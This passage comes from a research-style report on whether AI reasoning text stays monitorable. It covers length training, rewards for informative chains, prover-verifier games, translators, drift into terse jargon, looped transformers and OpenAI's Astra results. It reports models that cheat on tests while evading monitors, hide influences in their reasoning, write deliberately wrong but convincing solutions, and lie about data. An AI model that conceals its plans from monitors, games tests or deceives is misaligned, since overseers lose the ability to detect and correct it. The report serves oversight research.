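Results were worse on medical questions. The researchers added a sentence suggesting a wrong answer, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured it. Most of the trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but with the tightest target, 512 tokens, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Scores depended more on how much training had shortened a model's reasoning than on its final length. For example, Olmo3-7B with the tightest target wrote longer chains than Qwen3-8B did under a fixed limit, but it scored 0.49 and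 Qwen3-8B scored 0.83.

The reasoning text sometimes left out the suggestion. Among answers where Qwen3-8B followed the suggestion, the monitor classified the reasoning as ignoring it in 40%, up from 6% before training. In other cases, the text mentioned the suggestion but misstated its role. Qwen3-4B would make a clinical argument and add that the colleagues were right, as though their opinion merely confirmed its own. The share of such cases rose from 11% to 37%. A monitor that only searched for mentions of the colleagues would find them but miss their influence on the answer.

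Other tests have given mixed results. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues found in 2025 that a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, while Kaufmann and colleagues found in 2026 that a length penalty reduced it in simple artificial tasks. Bakker and Anwar shortened the reasoning of a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, from a median of 681 tokens to 230 on one set of science questions. They rated legibility and coverage on the 0-to-4 scales of Emmons and colleagues and combined them into one score. On a related set of questions, that score fell modestly for so large a cut, from 3.79 to 3.48.

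So a moderate length limit appears much less harmful than a penalty for bad thoughts, at least for detecting outside influences on an answer. None of these tests involved agents doing long tasks with tools, where misbehaviour would matter more.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

The reward that Bakker and Anwar propose ignores both how long the text is and how it looks. It measures how closely the chain of thought is tied to the output that follows. The model produces $n$ attempts at the same prompt $x$, each with a chain $c_i$ and an output $y_i$. The reward for an attempt is

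$$r_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\left[\log \pi(y_i \mid x, c_i) - \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(y_i \mid x, c_k)\right)\right]$$

where $|y_i|$ is the length of the output. The first term measures how probable the output is after its own chain, and the second how probable it is on average after all the chains in the group.

Suppose a model makes four attempts, each with a one-token output. If one output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the others, the average is 0.3 and the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If its probability is 0.3 after every chain, the reward is zero. A bland chain that could equally precede honest work or cheating therefore gets no reward, even if it is pleasant to read. In the earlier programming example, such a chain received full reward as long as the program passed.

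The reward also doesn't depend on whether the model behaves well. A chain of thought that states a plan to cheat and leads to cheating can score as highly as one that states a plan to work honestly and leads to honest work. This removes the incentive to hide a bad plan but gives the model no direct incentive to abandon it.

A model could still earn the reward by inventing a private code, in which harmless phrases stand for particular outputs. To discourage this, the researchers penalise the model if the outputs that follow a given chain change, as they would if it gave old words new meanings. They also concentrate the training on the less informative chains, so that the model can't raise its average by improving chains that are already clear.

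They tried the method on two models that they had deliberately made harder to monitor. They had trained one to pass programming tests while evading a monitor. They had trained the other on synthetic documents about concealing product defects from customers and about a monitor that looked for such plans. The second model's plans became harder to read, even though the documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning and nobody rewarded the model for disguising its own.

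| Model | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after | Caught by monitor before | Caught by monitor after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (cheating on tests) | 86.3% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Customer support (denying a known defect) | 55.6% | 24.5% | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The monitor still missed most of the programming model's cheating. But because the model cheated much less, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of its attempts to about 17%. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the penalty against private codes, the monitor caught more of the cheating (54.5%) but also raised false alarms on 20.1% of honest attempts.

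Much of the improvement came from changes in the models' behavior that the reward did not target. The researchers showed that the new chains caused the improvement by giving the damaged programming model chains written by the retrained versions. It solved 47.6% of the tasks with those chains and 12.0% with its own. The model could already write correct programs, and retraining made it more likely to produce reasoning that led to them.

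The researchers also retrained the model whose reasoning they had shortened. Retraining recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability.

Bakker and Anwar also report gains for models they had not damaged. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a small monitor read the reasoning and predicted whether the answer would be safe, and its accuracy rose from 60.5% to 70.2%. They have weaker evidence for their claim that the retrained models' reasoning matters more to the answer. In a test based on the method of Du and colleagues, for prompts with a misleading cue, the share of chains with at least one consequential step rose from 24% to 32%, but the margins of error overlapped and the chains had become about twice as long.

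These results don't yet show that developers can safely drop the rule against rewarding the chain of thought. The researchers caused the damage themselves and repaired it soon afterwards. Nobody knows whether the method works on faults that arise naturally in stronger models, or whether its benefits survive later training.

### Telling a model to reason cleanly

An instruction in the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't create a lasting habit of concealment. The instruction works only if the model can control its reasoning when asked, and most models are bad at this.

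OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports a test of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters, to avoid certain words relevant to the problem, or to add a given word to every sentence. The models followed the instruction in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases. They often wrote in the chain of thought that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it.

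Larger models were somewhat better at controlling their reasoning. Control was harder when the reasoning was longer, and reinforcement learning sharply reduced models' ability to do it. One model's success rate fell by more than a factor of ten during training on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised success rates slightly.

These rates are discouraging for anyone who wants to use a prompt to require simple reasoning, since even the best model failed to follow about five in six instructions. But the failures are useful for monitoring, because a model that can't avoid a word when asked to will probably also struggle to keep an incriminating plan out of its text. If models became good at following such instructions, prompts would work, but examiners would have less reason to believe the text. A chain of thought without any sign of a plan could then come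 from a model that had no plan or from one that deliberately left it out.

However, how well a model obeys instructions about its reasoning does not fully show how well it could conceal something. Writing in lowercase is quite different from hiding an intention, and OpenAI acknowledges that its tasks are only stand-ins. Testing models that actually pursue bad aims would be better, but such models are hard to find. A model can also leave things out without deliberately controlling its reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually failed to mention the hints it used, and the programming model that Baker and colleagues trained hid its cheating because training rewarded this.

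A model that learns to control one feature of its written reasoning may not gain control over the rest. Lewis-Lim and colleagues taught models to adjust the length of their reasoning to a token target given in the prompt. Qwen3-4B lost little monitorability on the medical questions with a loose target of 3,000 tokens, and even at 512 tokens its reasoning showed when it was telling users what they wanted to hear.

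Training a model to shorten its reasoning may nevertheless make that reasoning more controllable in other respects. Before such training, GPT-OSS-120B followed 3.17% of the instructions in the science part of OpenAI's test. After Bakker and Anwar trained it to be brief, it followed 9.05%. Part of the increase occurs because a short text has fewer chances to break a rule, but the rate was still 6.07% after they adjusted for length. The adjustment relies on an average from other models, so the size of the remaining increase is uncertain. Their training for informative reasoning did not bring the rate back down.

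OpenAI has said it will report controllability for its new frontier models, beginning with GPT-5.4 Thinking, as an early warning that models are getting better at shaping or hiding their reasoning. It doesn't yet know why the rates are so low or whether they will stay low as models improve.

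## What does readable reasoning cost, and can a separate translator avoid the cost?

A developer can train a model to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. When OpenAI researchers tried this in 2024, the model's solutions became easier to check, but it solved fewer problems than a model trained only to give correct answers. This loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax. Several researchers have since argued that a developer can avoid most of it by having one model find the answer and another write it up.

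### A game with a helpful and a sneaky prover

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded only correct answers. The model got much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that their errors nearly doubled.

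To address this, the researchers set up a game between a strong model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier scores how likely each is to be correct. The same prover is prompted to play either a helpful or a sneaky role. It is rewarded for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but they must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky one.

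The game aims at a property the researchers call checkability. Let $c(x,z)$ be 1 if solution $z$ to problem $x$ ends in the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let $v(x,z)$ be 1 if the verifier accepts the solution. A helpful prover $h$ is checkable if two conditions hold:

- Completeness: $c(x,h(x)) = v(x,h(x)) = 1$ for every problem, so its solutions are always right and the verifier always accepts them.
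- Soundness: for any prover $\pi'$ of the same kind, $c(x,\pi'(x)) = 0$ implies $v(x,\pi'(x)) = 0$, so no such prover can get a wrong solution accepted.

Without soundness, a prover that is only persuasive would qualify, since a verifier that accepts everything also accepts every correct solution. Kirchner and colleagues prove that both conditions can hold exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover responds as well as it can. The proof assumes the prover could be any function from problems to solutions. Real networks are more limited, so the experiments could only approximate the result.

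Training proceeds in rounds. The verifier learns to rank right solutions above wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds, and the prover then trains against it. In the version that worked best, the researchers subtracted the average verifier score for a group of solutions from each solution's score to get $V'$, and set the reward at

$$R = \begin{cases} +V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution suits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

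Suppose the prover, in its helpful role, writes four solutions to one problem (the scores are invented):

| Solution | Verifier's score | $V'$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but convincing | 2 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Right and fairly convincing | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Right but hard to follow | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1 | −1.5 | −1 |

A correct solution that is hard to follow does no better than an unconvincing wrong one, so training discourages methods that work but that the prover can't make clear to the verifier. This is a plausible source of the tax.

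The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. They suspect that helpful and sneaky solutions came to differ in style, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to find mistakes.

### What the game did to accuracy and to human checkers

The sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. An early one, for a problem about a lemonade stall, included speculation about the seller's relatives. In a later problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The sneaky solution multiplies by five at both steps, which makes the father 75 instead of 45. The layout is tidy and the arithmetic is correct, so a hurried reader could easily miss the error.

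In the main test on people, 75 checkers made almost 16,000 judgements, again with 45 seconds for each. They became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions from round to round, and by the end they judged them about as well as solutions from before training. The helpful prover also solved many more problems than it had at the start, but according to OpenAI it improved only half as much as the model trained purely for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved 60% of the problems and the model trained purely for correctness solved 80%. These figures imply that the original model solved about 40%.

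People also got worse at judging the sneaky solutions, though the evidence is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten checkers who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. If the finding holds, training the model to write clear, correct solutions also makes it good at writing clear but wrong ones, because a single model plays both roles.

The verifier's size mattered too. It worked as a stand-in for a human reader when it was trained with roughly a thousandth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to read. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that better training settings might have helped in both cases. Still, a developer can't assume that text that suits one program will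 also suit people.

These are old models and easy problems, so the measured loss of accuracy is weak evidence about current systems. The researchers also suggest it may be an overestimate, because their prover's solution was both its working and its explanation. Pressure to explain clearly therefore limited how the prover could work. They propose letting one model reason for accuracy and training a second to turn the result into a justification people can read.

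### One language, and readable training data

DeepSeek-AI's reward for reasoning in one language required much less of the model and also reduced performance less. The reward was the share of a chain's words in that language, and according to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company added this score directly to the rest of the reward. A chain with 900 of its 1,000 words in English would score 0.9, so replacing the other 100 words would add only 0.1. If a correct answer is worth a full point, giving one up for purer English would lower the total reward. In a test on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, the language reward left performance in mathematics about the same and made coding slightly worse.

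*DeepSeek-R1* therefore shows that reasoning can be made somewhat more readable with little loss of performance, but it doesn't show the same for making reasoning checkable, since a chain entirely in English can still be impossible to follow. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) raises the question of whether a model could avoid even this loss by thinking in any language, including computer code, and having the result translated for users. It also points out that users have more confidence in a model when they can see and question its original reasoning.

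Readable text may also be less useful for teaching other models. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to answer questions about which events in a passage happened at the same time. Each model learned from one of four kinds of reasoning:

- DeepSeek R1's own chains of thought, keeping only those that ended in a correct answer.
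- Summaries of those chains in under 100 words, written by GPT-4o-mini.
- Explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards from the question, chain and answer.
- Correct reasoning assembled by an algorithm, which picked out the relevant facts from the passage.

R1's chains produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases. The algorithm's reasoning was correct at every step but gave worse results than both the summaries and the explanations.

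The researchers then showed each participant five examples of one kind of reasoning and asked for ratings from 1 to 5. They recruited 25 people for each kind, although the paper gives the total as both 100 and 125.

| Question | R1's chains | Summaries | Explanations | Algorithm's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could you follow each step without confusion? | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Was it free of major gaps and missing steps? | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
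| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

So the text that people found easiest to read made the worst training data, but the experiment can't separate the effect of clarity from that of length. R1's chains can be very long, while the summaries were short by design, and a model that learns to write short reasoning also learns to work through fewer steps.

The ratings for missing steps may matter more to an examiner. Participants thought that summaries of under 100 words had fewer gaps than the chains of thought they came from, even though summarizing can only remove content. Since no participant saw both, they were probably judging how smoothly the text read. Readers' satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether a simplified account is complete. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use chains of thought to improve performance and should produce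 separate explanations for people.

### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee built the kind of two-model system that Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. They first trained a solver only for correct answers and then froze it. A second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it.

Kim and Lee also change the definition of checkability. Completeness in the original game required every answer to be right, but they require only that the verifier accept the solution whenever the answer is right. This suits real systems better, because a model that gets some problems wrong can still write checkable solutions to the rest.

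The translator plays two roles. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's final answer. In the sneaky role, it must argue for a wrong answer, and the researchers tell it the right one so that it knows what to avoid. Changing the solver's answer in the faithful role, or giving the right one in the sneaky role, costs 2 points. So does any text that the verifier finds no more convincing than the average for the group. For text that clears both hurdles, the reward depends on $v'$, its verifier score relative to the group:

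- In the faithful role, the translator gains $v'$ if the solver was right and loses $v'$ if it was wrong.
- In the sneaky role, it gains $v'$.

Kim and Lee prove an equilibrium result like the earlier one. If the verifier commits to a strategy first and the translator gives its best response, the game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the completeness and soundness conditions hold. The theorem uses a simpler reward than the experiment, and this reward favours convincing text from the faithful translator even if the solver was wrong. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that both translators are then trying to trick the verifier. This does no harm if the verifier is perfect, but a real verifier makes mistakes, so a faithful translator could lead it to accept a wrong answer.

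They tested the system on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary game, with one model solving and explaining | 22.3% |

Adding the translator changed the result on about one problem, so the system appears to completely avoid the loss of accuracy that comes with readable reasoning. Much of this follows from the design. The translator learned to copy the solver's answer, and did so 99.8% of the time, so the system was bound to be about as accurate as the solver.

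The experiment provides much less evidence that the translated solutions were easier to check, which is what it needed to show. The translator's text generally became shorter and more structured. The sneaky translator also needed more training in the second round to find convincing wrong solutions, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool. But Kim and Lee did no tests with people.

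The comparison with the ordinary game may also exaggerate the tax. The single model in that game couldn't reason before writing its solution, which Kim and Lee say could have been another main cause of its low score. The solver and translator were versions of Llama 2, a 2023 model, so the experiment supports the principle but doesn't show how well it would work in a current system.

### Reasoning that other models can continue

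A developer might also avoid the cost without running a second model when the system is in use. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes REMUL, which trains a model by rewarding reasoning that other models can continue.

One model, the speaker, answers a question. The researchers cut its chain of thought after 25%, 50% and 75% of the lines and give each opening to three other models, the listeners, which finish the reasoning and answer for themselves. The reward counts how often they agree with the speaker:

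$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \mathbb{1}[a_{ij} = a]$$

Here $a$ is the speaker's answer and $a_{ij}$ is listener $i$'s answer from opening $j$. The reward runs from 0 to 9 and doesn't depend on whether the speaker is right.

Correctness comes from a separate stage of training. The researchers teach the model the right answers but apply the training signal only to the words of the answer, not to the reasoning before it. They compared this two-stage method with simpler kinds of training on four sets of reasoning problems. The averages for one speaker, Qwen3-14B, were:

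| Training | Accuracy | Hint acknowledged | Legibility (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 93.2 |
| Agreement with listeners only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 94.7 |
| Correctness only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 91.1 |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 93.2 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 94.1 |

The second column shows how often the model acknowledged a user's suggestion that had changed its answer. The reasoning was most legible after training for agreement and least legible after training only for correctness. The agreement reward alone reduced accuracy by about three percentage points, a small legibility tax. Accuracy stayed below that of the untrained model even when correctness was added to the same reward. When the model was trained for correctness and agreement in separate stages, accuracy, acknowledgement and legibility all improved a little.

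These gains are modest, and the legibility scores come from another language model, not from people. Sivakumaran and colleagues call a chain of reasoning faithful if a similarly capable model can follow it to the same answer. By that standard, a persuasive rationalization could count as faithful. To test for this, they checked whether the model's answers changed when they cut chains short or inserted mistakes. After REMUL training, the answers generally depended more on the reasoning, which is some evidence that the model hadn't just learned to sound persuasive.

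Directly rewarding the model for mentioning hints worked less well. The rate at which it acknowledged them rose to 78%, but its accuracy fell by about five points, and its answers depended less on its reasoning than before training. The model had learned to mention hints without becoming more open in general.

REMUL also made the reasoning more linear. Phrases such as "Wait" and "Hold on" fell from about 4.2 to 3.8 per chain. Sivakumaran and colleagues regard this as an improvement, because too much backtracking makes a chain hard to follow and may mean the model is exploring paths that don't contribute to the answer. But Du and colleagues found that, in a different model, doubts and self-checks were consequential more often than other steps. The phrase counts don't show whether the model needs fewer corrections or makes fewer of the ones it needs.

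### A reasoner and a presenter

Another proposal, associated with Daniel Kokotajlo and called "Shoggoth/Face" (later "Mind/Face"), is meant less to improve accuracy than to keep the reasoning honest. It splits a chatbot into two models. The reasoner works through the problem at length and reaches a conclusion, and the presenter reads this and writes the reply the user sees. When raters prefer a polite or well-organised reply, the resulting reward changes only the presenter's weights, so training does not directly push the reasoner to make its own text look good. One version adds a third model to summarise the reasoning accurately while leaving out dangerous details.

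Using separate weights for the reasoner and the presenter matters because training on a model's answers can also change its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a partial version of this separation within a single model. DeepSeek-AI scored only the final summary for helpfulness, to interfere less with the reasoning, but scored the whole response, including the reasoning, for harmlessness. The harmlessness scoring put direct pressure on the chain of thought to look safe, which separating the reasoner from the presenter is meant to prevent.

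Running two models, as the proposal requires, takes more computing power than running one, though at most about twice as much. Also, if the reasoner's reward depends on how well the presenter's reply scores, the reasoner could learn to plan how to please or deceive the raters. Supporters would expect those plans to appear in its text, where a monitor could find them. But if the developer later dropped the presenter and trained the reasoner to behave well by itself, that training might remove some of this planning while the rest continued without appearing in the written reasoning.

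An examiner should treat a presenter's text differently from a translator's. The translator is rewarded for convincing a verifier trained to reject false solutions. The presenter is rewarded for pleasing people, so even a clear reply from it may be a poor guide to the reasoning. The presenter protects the reasoner's text, but the examiner still has to read that text.

### What a checkable proof leaves out

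A translator is most useful when an examiner only needs to know whether an answer is right, because a valid proof shows this regardless of how the system found the answer. An examiner reading a chain of thought, by contrast, needs some confidence that the text reflects the computation. Kirchner and colleagues accept that their method is limited to checking solutions. They define legibility as what lets a reader verify a solution "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it", and they consider correctness more important than understanding when the stakes are high.

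But an examiner looking for misbehaviour often needs the part they ignore. Suppose a model finds the answer key to a mathematics test and copies the answer. A translator could still produce a valid proof, and the verifier would be right to accept it. The proof would show that the answer was correct, but not that the model had copied it.

A translator can also hide a solver's incompetence. In the salt-marsh problem that Puduppully and colleagues describe, the solution that adds manatees to ilea reaches the right total, 39, by luck. A good translator would write that 21 glands and 18 ilea make 39 organs. Anyone who read only the translation would have no reason to expect the solver to fail on a similar problem with different numbers.

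Kim and Lee's measure of faithfulness can't detect this kind of repair, because it compares only the final answers. Their translator could discard every step of the solver's reasoning, write its own proof and still count as perfectly faithful if it reached the same answer. A researcher who wanted to find out whether a translator preserves reasons would have to change a reason in the solver's text, leave the answer alone and see whether the translation reflected the change.

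The difficulty is greater for decisions that have no proof. In the invented loan case, the translator would receive the result of the vote, "refuse", and have to argue for it convincingly. It could cite unsteady income and leave out the postcode, and its final answer would still match the vote. Training the translator would also require a verifier that had learned from cases with known right answers. The bank has few of these because it never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. If the bank used its officers' past decisions instead, the verifier would learn what those officers found convincing, including any prejudices they had.

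Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their game is limited because it needs known answers, and they add that some judgements, such as recognising a face, are hard to justify in words. They suggest that future work might use other signals, such as whether several attempts agree. In the loan case, six of the ten attempts agreed on a refusal, but two of those six cited the postcode. Rewarding agreement would have made the refusal look better founded without testing whether the reasons were acceptable.

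So a translator can remove much of the cost of readable solutions, but an examiner who needs to know how the system reached its answer still needs the solver's own text. That text is useful only if people can understand it, and nothing in the translator's training keeps it understandable. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers, it ended up writing solutions that people could hardly follow. If that happened to a solver, its translator might still write proofs that passed every check, but nobody could compare them with the solver's reasoning.

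## Does reasoning stay readable if it is left alone?

The case for leaving the chain of thought alone depends on the text staying readable without the model being rewarded for readability. So far the leading models have mostly written in recognisable English, though their style is clipped and sometimes obscure. The bigger change in 2026 was that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, wrote out less reasoning than its predecessor.

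### Why the wording can drift

If training rewards only correct answers, any style that happens to go with more of them becomes more common. In an invented example, a model makes sixteen attempts at a problem, eight in full sentences and eight in shorthand. If five of each eight are correct, the gains and losses under DeepSeek-AI's formula cancel out within each style, and training makes neither style more common.

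But shorthand might help the model finish more of its work before it reaches a length limit. Suppose six of the shorthand attempts are correct and only four of the others. The average reward is then 0.625, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. The averages for the two styles are

$$\text{full sentences: } \frac{4(0.77) - 4(1.29)}{8} \approx -0.26 \qquad \text{shorthand: } \frac{6(0.77) - 2(1.29)}{8} \approx +0.26$$

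Training now makes shorthand more likely, although nobody asked for it.

The essay *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* compares this with how human languages change. Speakers slur and shorten words to save effort, but listeners still have to understand them, which slows the change and forces speakers to make up for what is lost. When English lost the word endings that showed who did what to whom, speakers came to show it with a fixed word order instead. A chain of thought has no such listener, because the model has to be able to use it but the reward doesn't depend on whether anyone else can.

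The model's earlier training on human writing limits how far its reasoning drifts from ordinary language, so Korbak and colleagues expect it to use words in their usual senses. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model actually writes. If a fully private code appeared in one attempt in 10,000, a group of sixteen attempts would include it about 0.16% of the time, and training would strengthen it only if it also helped the model earn more reward.

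Small departures from ordinary English are much easier to reach. People leave out "the" in their notes and stretch familiar words to new uses, so a model will do the same fairly often, and training can reinforce each step. Human language therefore makes a sudden jump into code unlikely but protects less against gradual drift. In his 2025 talk, Korbak listed drift away from legible English among four threats to monitoring.

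### How the text reads now

The best-known case of drift is OpenAI's o3. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published some of o3's chains of thought. In one, o3 wrote "We can glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" while deciding to lie about scientific data. According to *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning*, some of o3's odd words apparently had settled meanings, such as "watchers" for human overseers and "fudge" for sabotage. An examiner can learn those, but others, including "illusions", seemed to change meaning with context.

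Even so, o3 could describe its own deception clearly. When researchers gave it an environmental goal that conflicted with a user's request for the lowest cost, it wrote "we manipulated inputs" and called this deceptive. A monitor could catch that without understanding all of the reasoning.

The essay reports that the reasoning of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 was progressively more legible than o3's, and suggests that OpenAI deliberately corrected the drift toward illegible reasoning. That explanation is a guess, but if it is right, the improvement doesn't show that reasoning becomes readable again if left alone. Other developers' models don't provide a cleaner test, because Anthropic accidentally exposed some of its models' chains of thought to the reward signal.

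Later OpenAI models still write in a clipped style. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a chain from GPT-5.5 that begins "We need answer multiple choice. Need follow weird instruction." A few small words are missing, but the meaning is clear. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Astra compresses its reasoning more than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The testers could generally understand the raw text, but it contained more unclear phrases. They expected some of these, but not all, to make sense to someone who knew the context, such as OpenAI's categories for cyber requests.

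They ran this test on single exchanges. They also have preliminary evidence that Astra may write less legibly late in a long task, and long tasks are where an examiner would most want to read the reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, who described Astra's raw reasoning as "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret". He added that it was too early to say whether future models would show the same change.

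Anthropic has reported a similar change. It describes the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 as denser and more jargon-heavy than that of earlier models, and its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 has a section on illegible thinking. *On Thinkish*, written before either model came out, described the chains of thought of Anthropic's and Google's models as largely plain English, "for now".

An obscure passage may still be useful to the model. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on partly scrambled solutions, and these models still did far better than one that answered without any working. A developer who deleted the obscure parts, or trained the model to avoid them, might therefore make it less accurate. So far, terse reasoning has made the examiner's work harder but not impossible.

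### Reasoning in a loop

A model can also do more of its reasoning before it writes each word. In an ordinary transformer, the internal representation of a token passes through the network's layers once, and the system then writes the next token. With recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, the network feeds the output of one block of layers back into the same block several times first. If $h_0$ is the representation that enters the block and $g$ is what the block does to it, then

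$$h_{k+1} = g(h_k), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, r-1$$

and only $h_r$ goes on to the later layers. The results in between are lists of numbers that the model can work with but a person can't read. Researchers sometimes call them "neuralese".

Take an invented network of 60 layers whose middle 20 run four times. A token then passes through

$$20 + 4 \times 20 + 20 = 120$$

layers, twice as many as before, and the extra steps leave no text. The model can still write a chain of thought, because the loop takes place within the production of each token. With a few repetitions, it might skip some steps it would otherwise have written. With hundreds, it might hardly need to write at all. Looping thus weakens the argument that a long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text, and it weakens it further as the number of repetitions grows.

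Looping appeals to developers mainly because it saves money. Kahn reports that in some studies looped transformers matched ordinary ones while using 50% to 90% less computing power.

The Information reported at the start of September that Astra used the technique, but its source said the loss of visible reasoning wasn't necessarily a significant issue in Astra itself. Pachocki replied within hours that he wanted to prevent a race "kicked off by confused reporting". He wrote that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, which came out in 2023. He also promised to share more about Astra's architecture.

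Pachocki's figure changed some minds. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the news very bad if true, now wrote that the architecture was less bad than he had assumed, with only a minor increase in unreadable serial computation. But he urged companies to go no further until they had much better tools for alignment and interpretability. A commentator who posts as xuan had argued from the start that a modest loop is much like adding layers to a network. xuan would have worried about around a hundred full passes before each token, but thought this unlikely because such models are hard to train.

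The remaining objection is that other companies may copy the technique and take it further, which Kahn found worried several safety experts more than Astra itself. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wasn't too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective number of layers, but he thought the risk of gradually moving to a large number of loops was very serious. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research pointed out that OpenAI itself could now greatly increase the recurrence. His colleague Alex Mallen added that if groups of agents began to communicate in neuralese because it was more efficient, returning to readable reasoning might mean losing a lot of that efficiency.

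This worry applies however Astra turned out. A developer can raise the number of repetitions gradually, and each increase may look small compared with the last. A limit would have to set a maximum depth or a minimum level of monitorability, and someone outside the company would have to check that the model complied. According to The Stack, Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, called for shared bounds on monitorability for this reason.

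Another way to save computing power affects text that the model has already written. Kahn describes a method called Prefix Sliding, which keeps the original prompt and the last several thousand tokens of reasoning but discards many of those in between. Each new token then depends only on the prompt $x$ and a window of the most recent $w$ tokens:

$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{t-w}, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

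Unlike looping, this method still lets the model write its reasoning down. A developer who saves each token as it appears can keep the full record, even after the model loses access to most of it. But if the developer saves only what remains in the window at the end, an examiner will see the conclusion of a long chain of reasoning without its beginning.

### What OpenAI measured in Astra

OpenAI reported that Astra was substantially less monitorable than earlier models. In OpenAI's tests, Astra performed a task and another model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. In some tests, the researchers changed the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor had to say whether the change had influenced Astra's answer. In others, the monitor had to say which steps Astra had taken, or whether it had cheated.

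The score, g-mean², combines the share of positive cases that the monitor catches (TPR) with the share of negative cases that it correctly clears (TNR). It is the square of their geometric mean, which is simply their product:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but scores zero.

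At most lengths of reasoning, monitors that read only Astra's chain of thought did worse than monitors that read only GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that also saw the actions and outputs did worse with Astra too, but those that saw only the actions and outputs did better with Astra.

OpenAI attributes most of the fall in chain-of-thought monitorability to shorter chains, which often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. Astra also produced more chains that were empty or nearly empty. At medium reasoning effort, where Astra's chains were much shorter than Sol's, Astra scored lower than Sol on almost every test. On three tests, the gap largely disappeared when the researchers compared longer chains of similar length.

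A small sign of this appeared earlier, when OpenAI tracked the training of o3 and GPT-5.1. It found no material fall in monitorability on average, but on some tasks that the models could manage with less reasoning, their chains became shorter during training and monitorability dropped. Astra can manage many more tasks with less reasoning. A rule that every chain must be in clear English would do little about this, because it can't clarify reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

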